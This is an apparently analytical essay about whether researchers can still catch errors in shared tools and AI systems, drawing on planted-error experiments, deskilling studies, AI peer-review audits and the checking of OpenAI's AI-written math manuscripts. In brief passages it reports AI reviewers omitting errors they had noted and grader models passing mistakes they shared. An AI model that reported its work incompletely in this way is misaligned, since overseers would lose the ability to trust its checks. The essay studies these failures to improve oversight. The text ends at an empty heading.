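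These methods work better on people than on tools. If a chemist hesitates when asked about a calibration, the physicist has a reason to check it again. A statistics package cannot hesitate, and a chatbot is fluent whether or not it is right. If a group replaces its chemist with a tool, the physicist depends on the work as much as before but has less evidence for judging whether it is right.

Wagenknecht studied how scientists cope with depending on one another. She didn't study how often they catch mistakes, so we can't tell from her work whether talking the work through is a good substitute for having done it. We can get closer to an answer from the navigation studies, but only for teams whose members had done each other's jobs.

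### Who answers for the system

The philosopher Ronald Giere held that a team and its instruments can form a single cognitive system, but that only the people in it know anything, intend anything or bear responsibility for the result. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), he treats the Hubble Space Telescope as part of such a system, together with the computers that process its data and the scientists who interpret them. No part of this system could produce an image of a distant galaxy cluster on its own.

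One reason to agree with him is that such a system has no obvious boundary. Some galaxy clusters bend light as a lens does, magnifying the galaxies behind them. An astronomer who uses one could count it among her instruments, but she would hardly blame it for a mistake in her paper.

Giere's position fits Koskinen's rule that a scientist may rely on an instrument if a trustworthy person answers for it, but it does not guarantee that this person would notice a fault. In Jebeile's example of the Herschel observatory, an error can pass from one stage of processing to the next. On the ship, the plotter could often catch such an error because he had once done the earlier jobs himself. A large observatory recruits its engineers and astronomers separately, so it has to arrange its checks deliberately.

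### From a few teams to a discipline

Observing a team closely can reveal how something works, such as how careers and data run in the same direction, which a survey would probably miss. It is much less useful for learning how common a pattern is. Suppose that 40% of the groups in a discipline had no useful overlap. A researcher who picked three groups at random would still have a 22% chance of finding useful overlap in all three. Observers also need permission to enter a laboratory, and people in a badly run one have reasons to refuse, so the groups they study aren't a random sample.

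Errors are also harder to catch in a discipline than on a ship's bridge. The plotter sees a bad bearing within a minute, from a colleague he knows, while a journal reader sees a bad estimate a year later, from strangers, and usually without the intermediate numbers. Even if every team caught its own slips, a fault in a package they all used could get past all of them.

One way to test whether a whole community would notice an error is to plant one. Physicists did something close to this in 2010. The LIGO collaboration's detectors in the United States and the Virgo collaboration's detector in Italy were built to measure the minute stretching of space by gravitational waves, which nobody had yet detected directly. The collaborations had agreed that a few people could secretly add a false signal to the data by moving the detectors' mirrors as a real wave would. The other members knew this might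 happen, but not whether or when.

On 16 September, the software flagged a strong signal within minutes, and the collaborations alerted astronomers to point telescopes at its apparent source. They nicknamed the signal the Big Dog, after the constellation Canis Major. Over the following months they looked for ordinary causes, estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, with the paper ready, the leaders revealed that the signal had been planted.

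The collaborations passed the exercise by noticing the signal, searching for other explanations and reaching the conclusion that the data supported. Almost everyone believed at the time that the result might be real. The exercise tested people, software and procedures together, so it did not show whether anyone could have done the analysis without the software.

A field that depends on a statistics package could adapt the idea to test its reserve. The organisers would give some of the 1,000 users, with their consent, altered copies of the package at an unannounced time. These copies would contain a fault that biases the estimates for certain kinds of data. The organisers would record how many users noticed, how many told a specialist, and how long a warning took to reach everyone else. They would also need to list the affected analyses and keep them from being published, just as the physicists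 revealed the plant before they submitted their paper.

One such test would prove little. A field that catches only half of all faults has an even chance of passing once, but only about a 3% chance of passing five independent tests in a row. Users would also know that a test was possible and might check more carefully than usual, so the organisers would have to run the scheme until people stopped thinking about it. The organisers can also plant only the faults they can imagine. If they learned statistics from the same teachers as the users, they might never think to plant a fault that all the users would miss.

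## Experiments on who catches errors

The physicists who planted a false signal in 2010 tested a whole collaboration at once. Medical researchers have tested reviewers one at a time by planting mistakes in papers, and the reviewers did much worse than the collaboration.

### Planted mistakes in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor mistakes of method into each of three papers and sent every reviewer all three. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major mistakes in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

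Reviewers differed widely in how many mistakes they found. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one mistake or none.

Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flawed way of deciding which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Spotting a fatal flaw may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or those who already disliked the paper may have read it more carefully. Lack of knowledge was probably not the main reason reviewers missed the flaw, since most people who review clinical trials know what randomisation is for.

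Schroter and colleagues found that training reviewers had only small effects. After the first paper, some of the reviewers had face-to-face training and others worked through a self-taught package. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* mentions one journal whose self-taught package helped reviewers find errors, but the gain was marginal and had disappeared after six months.

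The same paper cites earlier research in which academic rank, formal research training and grant funding did not predict how well someone reviews. Job titles may therefore be a poor way to identify the people in a field who can still do the work.

These experiments don't measure how often a specialist would catch a fault in a tool. A journal reviewer usually reads a manuscript without running the analysis again. The planted mistakes were visible in the text, but nobody could have found the S-Plus fault just by reading a paper about air pollution. Still, the planted mistakes don't seem to have been unusually hard to catch. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers of real randomised trials identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting.

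### Experts who get a wrong suggestion

The BMJ's reviewers worked without suggestions from a machine. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of the ratings were wrong. The wrong ratings misled radiologists at every level of experience. The most experienced were misled less, but even they would have done better without the wrong ratings.

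Recent work on scientists is less direct. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) retell the case of a complexity theorist who used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The theorist noticed and corrected two problems in the draft: it left out relevant earlier work, and one lemma rested on a false assumption. Emami and colleagues think that without the theorist's expertise, the same process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper.

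They may well be right, but nobody gave the same draft to a beginner. Experts who caught an error are also overrepresented in published cases, since an expert who missed one would have reported a smooth collaboration.

Expertise also doesn't help if the system never shows the expert the doubtful step. Emami and colleagues gave an AI agent ten research tasks and a way to ask its user questions. When they only encouraged it to ask, it asked once and otherwise made its own assumptions when something was unclear. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions, but only 4% invited a correction. An automatic message answered every question, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real scientist would have helped.

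Google has since offered many experts an AI review of their own papers before they submitted them to one of two computer science conferences (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). At STOC, a theory conference, 124 authors answered a survey. Only 55.8% said the comments were mostly or entirely factual, yet 92.7% found the review very or mostly helpful. One of the most frequent complaints from the two conferences was that the system called a correct proof wrong.

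Presumably the authors could tell which comments to ignore. They had written the proofs themselves, so they were in the best position to judge. The survey could not show how many of them accepted a false criticism and "repaired" something that was fine, since an author who did that would probably have called the review helpful.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) gives a little support to Zhang's claim that people can't reliably verify work they took no part in producing. On the hardest problems, belief in the answers exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. The study was a pilot with no control group and 23 people in its last round.

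A better test for scientists would copy the mammography experiment. Researchers would give beginners and specialists the same outputs from a tool, some right and some wrong, and count how often each group accepted the wrong ones. They would also need to count how often each group rejected the right ones, because someone who rejects every output will catch every error but also lose every correct result.

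### When the specialists use the tool too

The ten specialists in the imagined field probably use the same package as everyone else, since it saves them time too. The best-known evidence of how using it might affect them comes from doctors.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, every doctor had done at least 2,000 examinations, and the system was available on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

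| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which unaided doctors found an adenoma fell by six percentage points, which would mean 60 fewer examinations with a finding in every 1,000. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this fall. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

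The study shows that the rate fell, but not that the AI caused the fall. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system for three months, and the review notes that the season, the mix of patients or a longer trend could explain some of the change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. Doctors may have hurried because they had nearly twice as much to do. Results over the same months from similar doctors who never got the system would have helped show whether the AI was responsible.

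The examinations with AI don't settle it either. Their rate of 25.3% is higher than the later unaided rate, which is what one would expect if the system helps. But it is lower than what the doctors had achieved on their own before. A loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would produce this pattern, and so would a heavier workload that lowered both of the later rates. (Each of these two differences is also small enough to be chance.)

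Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, said in a media release on Scimex that frequent AI use may have skewed earlier randomised trials. Those trials found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, but the doctors working without it may already have been worse than usual. The same could happen in research. If a field tests its tool only against the unaided work of people who normally use it, the tool will seem more useful as those people get worse at working without it.

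The Polish study measured how well doctors did the whole task without the tool, but not whether they would notice the AI's own mistakes, such as an adenoma it failed to mark. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant exposure to AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when it is absent. If so, the doctors may still have the skill but be paying less attention, and a few weeks without the system might restore their old detection rate, though the study didn't test this.

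Longer dependence may do more lasting damage. Scientific American also describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system that didn't involve AI for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. To distinguish a lapse of attention from a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow people with different amounts of experience over time. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is based on this idea.

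All of these people had the skill before the tool arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, studied people who were still learning. As Scientific American reports, they gave 52 software engineers a basic programming task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in the code.

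Because the engineers were randomly assigned, this experiment is better evidence about causes than the Polish study. It is also narrower, since the quiz covered a single task that the engineers had just done. It didn't test how much either group would remember a year later, or whether the engineers with the assistant would have caught up on a second task. Emami and colleagues conclude that the way people work with an AI system affects what they learn, so a different kind of help might have done less harm.

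The two studies suggest that the reserve could lose skill among both current specialists and new recruits. Suppose regular use of the tool lowered each specialist's chance of catching a fault by a fifth, about as much as detection fell in Poland. In the earlier example, the chance of a warning within two years would drop from 99% to 97% with ten specialists, and from 36% to 29% with one. A large reserve could absorb that loss, but it would have more trouble with recruits who learned the method with an AI assistant and are weakest at diagnosis, which is what ordinary users most need a specialist for.

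To know whether its specialists can still do the work without the tool, a field would have to test them without it from time to time. It might also ask them to do part of their ordinary work by hand, although Mori says there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### A second AI system as the checker

Scientists could also have another AI system check the work, since it wouldn't get tired or leave the field. This works only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first.

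*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

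They also tried using one model to grade the others. The grader gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it made the same ones.

Newer results on a narrower subject look worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A Colombian lawyer reading all 15 answers could presumably have picked out the right one more often than the vote did.

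The ecologist can use such figures to work out how much a second model's agreement should raise confidence in an answer. Suppose the second model agrees with the first on 90% of the questions the first gets right, and is wrong on half of those the first gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the second will repeat the first's mistake on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the questions the first gets wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.3 = 3. In the earlier example, agreement with an independently written program multiplied the odds by about 20.

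AI systems differ more from one another in which mistakes they find when reviewing a paper than in how they answer multiple-choice questions, which supply a tempting wrong answer. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used AI models to insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general inconsistencies, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers.

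The best AI reviewer found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Two small models trained specially for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. Leading models also differed widely when asked in one sentence to referee the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Knowing that an AI has checked a paper therefore means little without also knowing which AI it was and what instructions it had.

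Two of the better systems worked in different ways. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, always opens the cited papers and compares them with the claim. Claude Code, a general programming agent, could look up papers but never did, though it wrote short programs to check the numbers. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code found 91%. The errors each missed were almost unrelated, so together they would miss only about 2%. For citation errors, Skepthical found 47% and Claude Code found 27%, so even with the same independence they would together miss about 39%.

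Other tests also found partial overlap. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), all three models caught only about a third of what at least one of them caught. Human reviewers and AI systems commented on largely different paragraphs, so a journal that replaced its reviewers with AI would lose some comments and gain others. This doesn't show whose comments were right.

Pooling several AI systems can catch errors that the best one misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing.

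The other seven errors fell in a common blind spot, meaning that every checker missed them for the same reason. In all seven cases, Litvak had removed something from the paper rather than added something wrong. From one paper, for example, he cut the details of the plan the researchers had registered in advance and their statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did. Adding another system of the same kind would probably not help.

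Litvak's 71% is not directly comparable to the roughly 30% of errors that BMJ reviewers found in 2008, because the two groups read different papers with different mistakes in them. Litvak also threw out his first set of errors because the models found them too easily. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in its best run, about 51 per paper, and the eleven AI systems Litvak lists made 3,641 between them, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

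Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, each time it reads a paper, raises ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten readings, a person would have to go through about 100 problems to find one that matters.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms using copies of the papers with no planted errors. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10% overall, but their comments on mathematics were much less reliable. For the leading systems combined, 30% of the comments on mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. If a machine learning researcher couldn't follow the mathematics and changed every formula the systems objected to, she would spoil about two correct formulas for every one she repaired. The ratio would be better in a paper with more real errors, but she would still need someone to tell her which objections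 to accept.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's system on 29 real mistakes in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. The mistakes came from a collection described in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which includes only errors that the authors admitted or a retraction notice confirmed. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 in response to a single request. Google's full system, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computing on the difficult ones, found 26.

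This result is impressive and goes well beyond what AI systems managed when the collection first appeared. But Google was testing its own product, used a small number of papers, and gave no rate of false alarms. People had found all 29 mistakes before the test began, so the test doesn't cover mistakes that both people and AI systems overlook.

Not every recent result is as good. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error of logic. The best system, which used a much smaller model than Google's, found 27% of the errors. In some of its failures, it had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

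People also have to check the tests. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, AI models planted the errors, and a panel of three AI models decided whether each review had found them. For the astrophysics papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both planted the errors and was part of the panel. A human checked the panel's decisions for only one paper. Litvak worked with Claude, spot-checked the results and says he did not go through all 100 errors by hand. AI models may tend to plant the kinds of error that AI models are good at finding. It would take a specialist who knows how research in her field goes wrong to identify which kinds are missing.

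## How errors in shared research tools were found

Somebody needs a reason to suspect a real error before looking for it, whereas an experimenter already knows where a planted error is. In four well-documented cases, scientists relied for years on a faulty tool or analysis, and the people who found the errors had quite different reasons for looking.

### Brain scans of people doing nothing

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain. If researchers tested every cube separately at the usual 5% significance level, many would look active by chance alone. Many researchers therefore look for clusters of neighbouring cubes that are active together. Their software estimates how large a cluster chance could produce and reports only clusters larger than that.

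Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three most common fMRI analysis packages on scans of 499 healthy people who had done no task in the scanner. They analysed the scans as if the people had done a task, and compared randomly drawn groups. Since the groups did not really differ, every significant cluster was a false positive. Across about three million analyses, the packages should have produced false positives 5% of the time, but with some settings they did so up to 70% of the time.

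The main cause was a wrong assumption about how quickly the resemblance between neighbouring cubes fades with distance. It fades more slowly in real scans, so chance produces larger clusters than the packages allowed for. The packages did much better when users set a strict threshold for counting a cube as active. While testing them, Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in one of the three, though its developers later judged the bug's effect to be fairly small.

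Eklund and colleagues tested fMRI's most common statistical methods because, they wrote, nobody had validated them on real data in the technique's 25 years. No one had reported a strange result. Eklund had found a similar problem in 2012, when he tested one package on scans of single people. He had also written software that ran such analyses quickly on graphics cards, and other laboratories had made their scans public. His coauthor Nichols was a statistician who had worked on such methods for years. An ordinary user could hardly have found the fault from her own study, because a false cluster there would look like a discovery.

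Their first estimate of the damage was much too high. The paper said that the results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, which was roughly the number of all fMRI studies. The journal soon published a correction that replaced the figure with "a number of". Nichols then estimated that about 15,000 papers had used cluster methods with a correction for multiple tests, and that about 3,500 of these had used the lax threshold that caused the worst trouble. Even among those, many strong effects would survive a better analysis. (He also estimated that about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests at all, which is arguably the bigger problem.)

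### A script that depended on the order of its files

In 2014, Willoughby, Jansma and Hoye published a procedure that helps chemists work out a molecule's structure. A chemist proposes a structure, calculates the signals it should give in a magnetic field, and compares them with the measured ones. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, so the scripts that came with the procedure average the signals over those shapes, giving more weight to the common ones.

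The scripts read the weights from one set of files and the signals from another, and matched them by their position in each list. But the command that listed the files left their order to the operating system. Suppose a molecule spends 80% of its time in a shape with a signal at 170 and 20% in one with a signal at 176. The correct average is 171.2. If the two sets of files are listed in different orders, the script prints 174.8 and gives no warning.

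Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaii, noticed the problem in 2019 when he checked a colleague's calculations and got different numbers. Bhandari Neupane and colleagues (2019), who reported the glitch in a paper on compounds from a cyanobacterium, ran the same files on four operating systems. Two gave 173.2, and the others gave 172.4 and 172.7. Once the group knew that the result depended on the computer, the cause was not hard to find, and the repair was a line or so of code that sorts the files.

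Press reports said the error might affect more than 100 papers, and some said more than 150. These figures counted all papers that cited the procedure, including some that never used the scripts and others that used them on a system that happened to list the files correctly. Nobody seems to have published a recount like the one Nichols made for fMRI.

### Proteins in mirror image

In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein from a large family that carries substances, including drugs, through cell membranes. Chang had used his laboratory's own program, which was not part of any standard package. The program swapped two columns of data and so produced a mirror image of the structure. Proteins have a definite handedness, but the 2001 map of MsbA was too blurred to show it.

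The laboratory used the program for further structures over the next few years. In 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, in Zurich, published a much sharper structure of a related protein, and it didn't fit Chang's. Chang investigated, found the swapped columns and retracted five papers. Other laboratories had relied on the program's output without using the program themselves, and by then the 2001 paper had more than 300 citations.

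Years earlier, some biochemists had obtained results that contradicted the structure. One of them, David Clarke of the University of Toronto, had trouble persuading journals to accept his evidence, *Science* reported. Editors and referees trusted the published structure more than the people who had noticed that something was wrong.

### A cancer test that other doctors wanted to use

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that they could use the activity of a tumour's genes to predict which drugs would work against it. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two of the centre's biostatisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to work out how it was done.

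When Baggerly and Coombes couldn't reproduce published results on predicting patients' response to chemotherapy, they tried one mistake after another on the published data until they got the numbers in print. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009) describes the errors they found. Lists of genes had slipped by one row, so that each name stood next to another gene's data. Some samples appeared more than once. In some cases the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed, and a predictor trained on those labels could steer patients towards the drugs least likely to help them.

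Baggerly and Coombes had published their first criticism in 2007, about a year after the original paper. Duke nevertheless began clinical trials that used the predictors, and more than 100 patients enrolled. The university suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after a review, and stopped them for good only after *The Cancer Letter*, a newsletter, reported in 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar.

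Unlike the fMRI recount, which had made the damage look smaller, later findings in this case made it look worse. About ten more papers were eventually withdrawn or retracted by their authors, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by using false data. *The Cancer Letter* revealed that Bradford Perez, a medical student in the laboratory, had written down serious doubts about the method in 2008, and that his superiors had talked him out of pursuing them.

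### What the finders had in common

| Case | Exposed | Time until someone found it | Who found it and why they looked | Parts of fallback competence at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI clusters | First estimate 40,000 papers, later about 3,500 at greatest risk | Over 20 years for the method, 15 for the bug | Specialists, who wanted to validate the method on real data | Noticing by means of a test with a known answer, then diagnosing |
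| Chemistry scripts | Over 100 papers cited the procedure; how many were wrong is unknown | 5 years | A graduate student using the scripts to verify a colleague's work | Redoing, which led to noticing and diagnosing |
| Chang's structures | Five retracted papers and the many that relied on them | 5 years | Specialists from another laboratory, who were studying a related protein | Redoing by others, then diagnosing by Chang |
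| Duke predictors | About ten retracted papers and over 100 patients | About 1 year, then 3 more before the trials ended | Specialists, whose medical colleagues wanted to use the method | Redoing and diagnosing |

Specialists found the errors in three of the four cases. Luo came closest to being an ordinary user, though with more programming skill than many chemists have. This pattern favours the community view. But the specialists at MD Anderson looked only because doctors who could not have done the analysis themselves had asked them to, and users have to be able to make such requests.

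In every case, whoever found the error had a second answer to compare with the tool's, and examining the tool's output alone was not enough. Eklund and colleagues knew that the true difference was zero, Luo had his colleague's numbers, and the crystallographers in Zurich had the structure of their own protein. People often notice an error only by redoing the work, so the four parts of fallback competence are less separate in practice than in theory. The finders taught others afterwards by publishing repaired scripts, safer settings and accounts of what had gone wrong.

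The Duke and MsbA cases also show that a reserve can notice an error and still fail to stop it. Clarke and Perez had doubts years before the retractions. Researchers who assume they would have heard of any serious fault by now should also allow for the time that editors, universities and senior colleagues take to listen.

### 722 manuscripts from one AI model

These errors came to light one at a time, whereas on 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts to check at once. An unreleased OpenAI model produced all of them, in 372 groups of related results. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts list no human author. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI published the results it judged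 significant enough.

About 42% of the main results have a computer-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which takes the figure from OpenAI's repository. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%. The two figures total about 92%, not 100%, perhaps because the company counted some other kind of check as full verification.

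Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve. Those failures affect how much one should trust the unchecked successes. Suppose the model correctly solved 300 of 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 apparent solutions, or about one in five, would be wrong. I made up the 300 and the 2%, and nobody outside the company knows the real figures.

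### What a machine-checked proof settles

A Lean proof rules out sign errors and logical mistakes in the formal argument, but specialists must still judge whether the formal statement is the intended theorem, which is easy to get wrong. If the person translating the theorem writes a condition that no object can meet, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about objects that meet it.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated 50 theorems from this leading journal into formal statements by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then found mistakes that the reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50 translations, though people still had to decide which of the reported mistakes were real. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial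 one. In a larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had made 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

A written proof can be wrong even when its claim has been correctly stated and proved in a formal language such as Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product equals −1, whereas the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the claim, which would mislead anyone who took it as a check on the written argument.

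Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The company had released that proof in September, before the 722 manuscripts. At one step, the paper claims to control a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the Lean code proves a weaker result that needs five. Hansen thinks the formal proof solves the problem and merely differs from the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that a computer has checked it.

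### Who has examined the rest

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. *'Give this paper a good review'*, a Retraction Watch page of recent news, explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had found the problems.

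Outside examination has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) goes through 38 of the 372 groups of results for new ideas but does not certify the proofs. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

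Some of the manuscripts are hard for anyone to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He had the expertise to check such a proof, but this one was too badly written for that to help much.

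Another AI system, OSVerify, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it checked. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), who built it, describe it in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One agent goes through a proof at several levels of detail and lists everything that might be wrong. A second agent decides whether each suspected mistake is unfounded, minor or fatal. Liu, who helped to write both papers, says that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions survived revision.

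The 11 preprints all claimed progress on central problems, so they are not a random sample of the 722. The finding suggests mistakes are common in the release, but we can't tell from it how many of the main results are false.

A checker of this kind can reduce the work of human experts but not replace them. In a test on research-level problems, using a deliberately weak model, Nie and colleagues set OSVerify to reject no more than 5% of the valid solutions. With extra training, it rejected about 62% of the invalid ones. If 100 of 1,000 manuscripts were invalid, a checker with those rates would reject 107, including 45 valid ones, and pass 893, including 38 invalid ones. Experts would have to sort through the rejected manuscripts and would have no particular reason to check those that passed.

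Repeating an ordinary AI check isn't a reliable remedy either. Liu describes a draft proof of a conjecture in number theory that three leading AI systems reviewed over twelve rounds and found no errors in. OSVerify then found one that affected the argument in three places. Liu co-wrote the proof and has an interest in the checker, so this is an insider's anecdote. Still, a reader who knew only of the twelve clean reviews would have been too confident in the proof.

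### When the judges already know the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They then asked the papers' own authors to assess the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected the research in both cases. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol.

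These authors had already done the work themselves, so they could check the agents' answer against their own. The people who found the errors in the older cases had also needed a second answer for comparison. The agents could not look the answer up because the papers were unpublished.

Two cases are very few, though. Even if authors would accept half of all such work, they would reject both of two pieces a quarter of the time. An author may also judge an approach too harshly because it differs from her own, and companies have released stronger models since. The larger problem is that such judges are rare. People will mostly give a question to an AI system because nobody has answered it yet, so no author will have her own result to compare.

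### The errors that nobody found

We know only about the errors that somebody found, such as the swapped columns and the faults in the fMRI packages, so we can infer little from them about how many errors a community misses. These cases probably also make errors look easier to find than they are, because a second method could detect each one and somebody had the means and motive to use it. A second method would not reveal an error that every available method shares.

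The record also makes errors look shorter-lived than they are. A fault that entered a tool in 2014 can appear in a 2026 list only if somebody found it within twelve years. Suppose half of all faults last five years and the other half last forty. For a long time, a list of recent cases would contain only the first half, and anyone using it would estimate that faults last five years.

Comparing two independent checks gives an estimate of some of the errors that both missed. Suppose two teams check the same 100 manuscripts without comparing notes. The first finds errors in 20 and the second in 15, with ten manuscripts on both lists. The second team found half of the manuscripts on the first team's list, so perhaps it finds about half of all those with errors. Its 15 would then be about half of the total, which would be about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five would remain that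 neither caught.

Mathematicians could try this on the manuscripts without Lean proofs, and researchers in a field could try it on papers that share a statistics package. The calculation assumes that each team's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other team has found it. If both teams rely on the same AI checker, or learned from the same textbook, they will tend to find and miss the same errors, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

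## Fields where few specialists remain

That estimate requires two teams of people who can check a manuscript, and some fields would struggle to assemble even one. Insect taxonomy is short of specialists now. A branch of algebra and a nuclear weapons plant ran short decades ago, so we can see how long each took to recover. Weather centres, however, have kept using their older method and kept its experts while adding new AI models.

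### Counting the people who can name an insect

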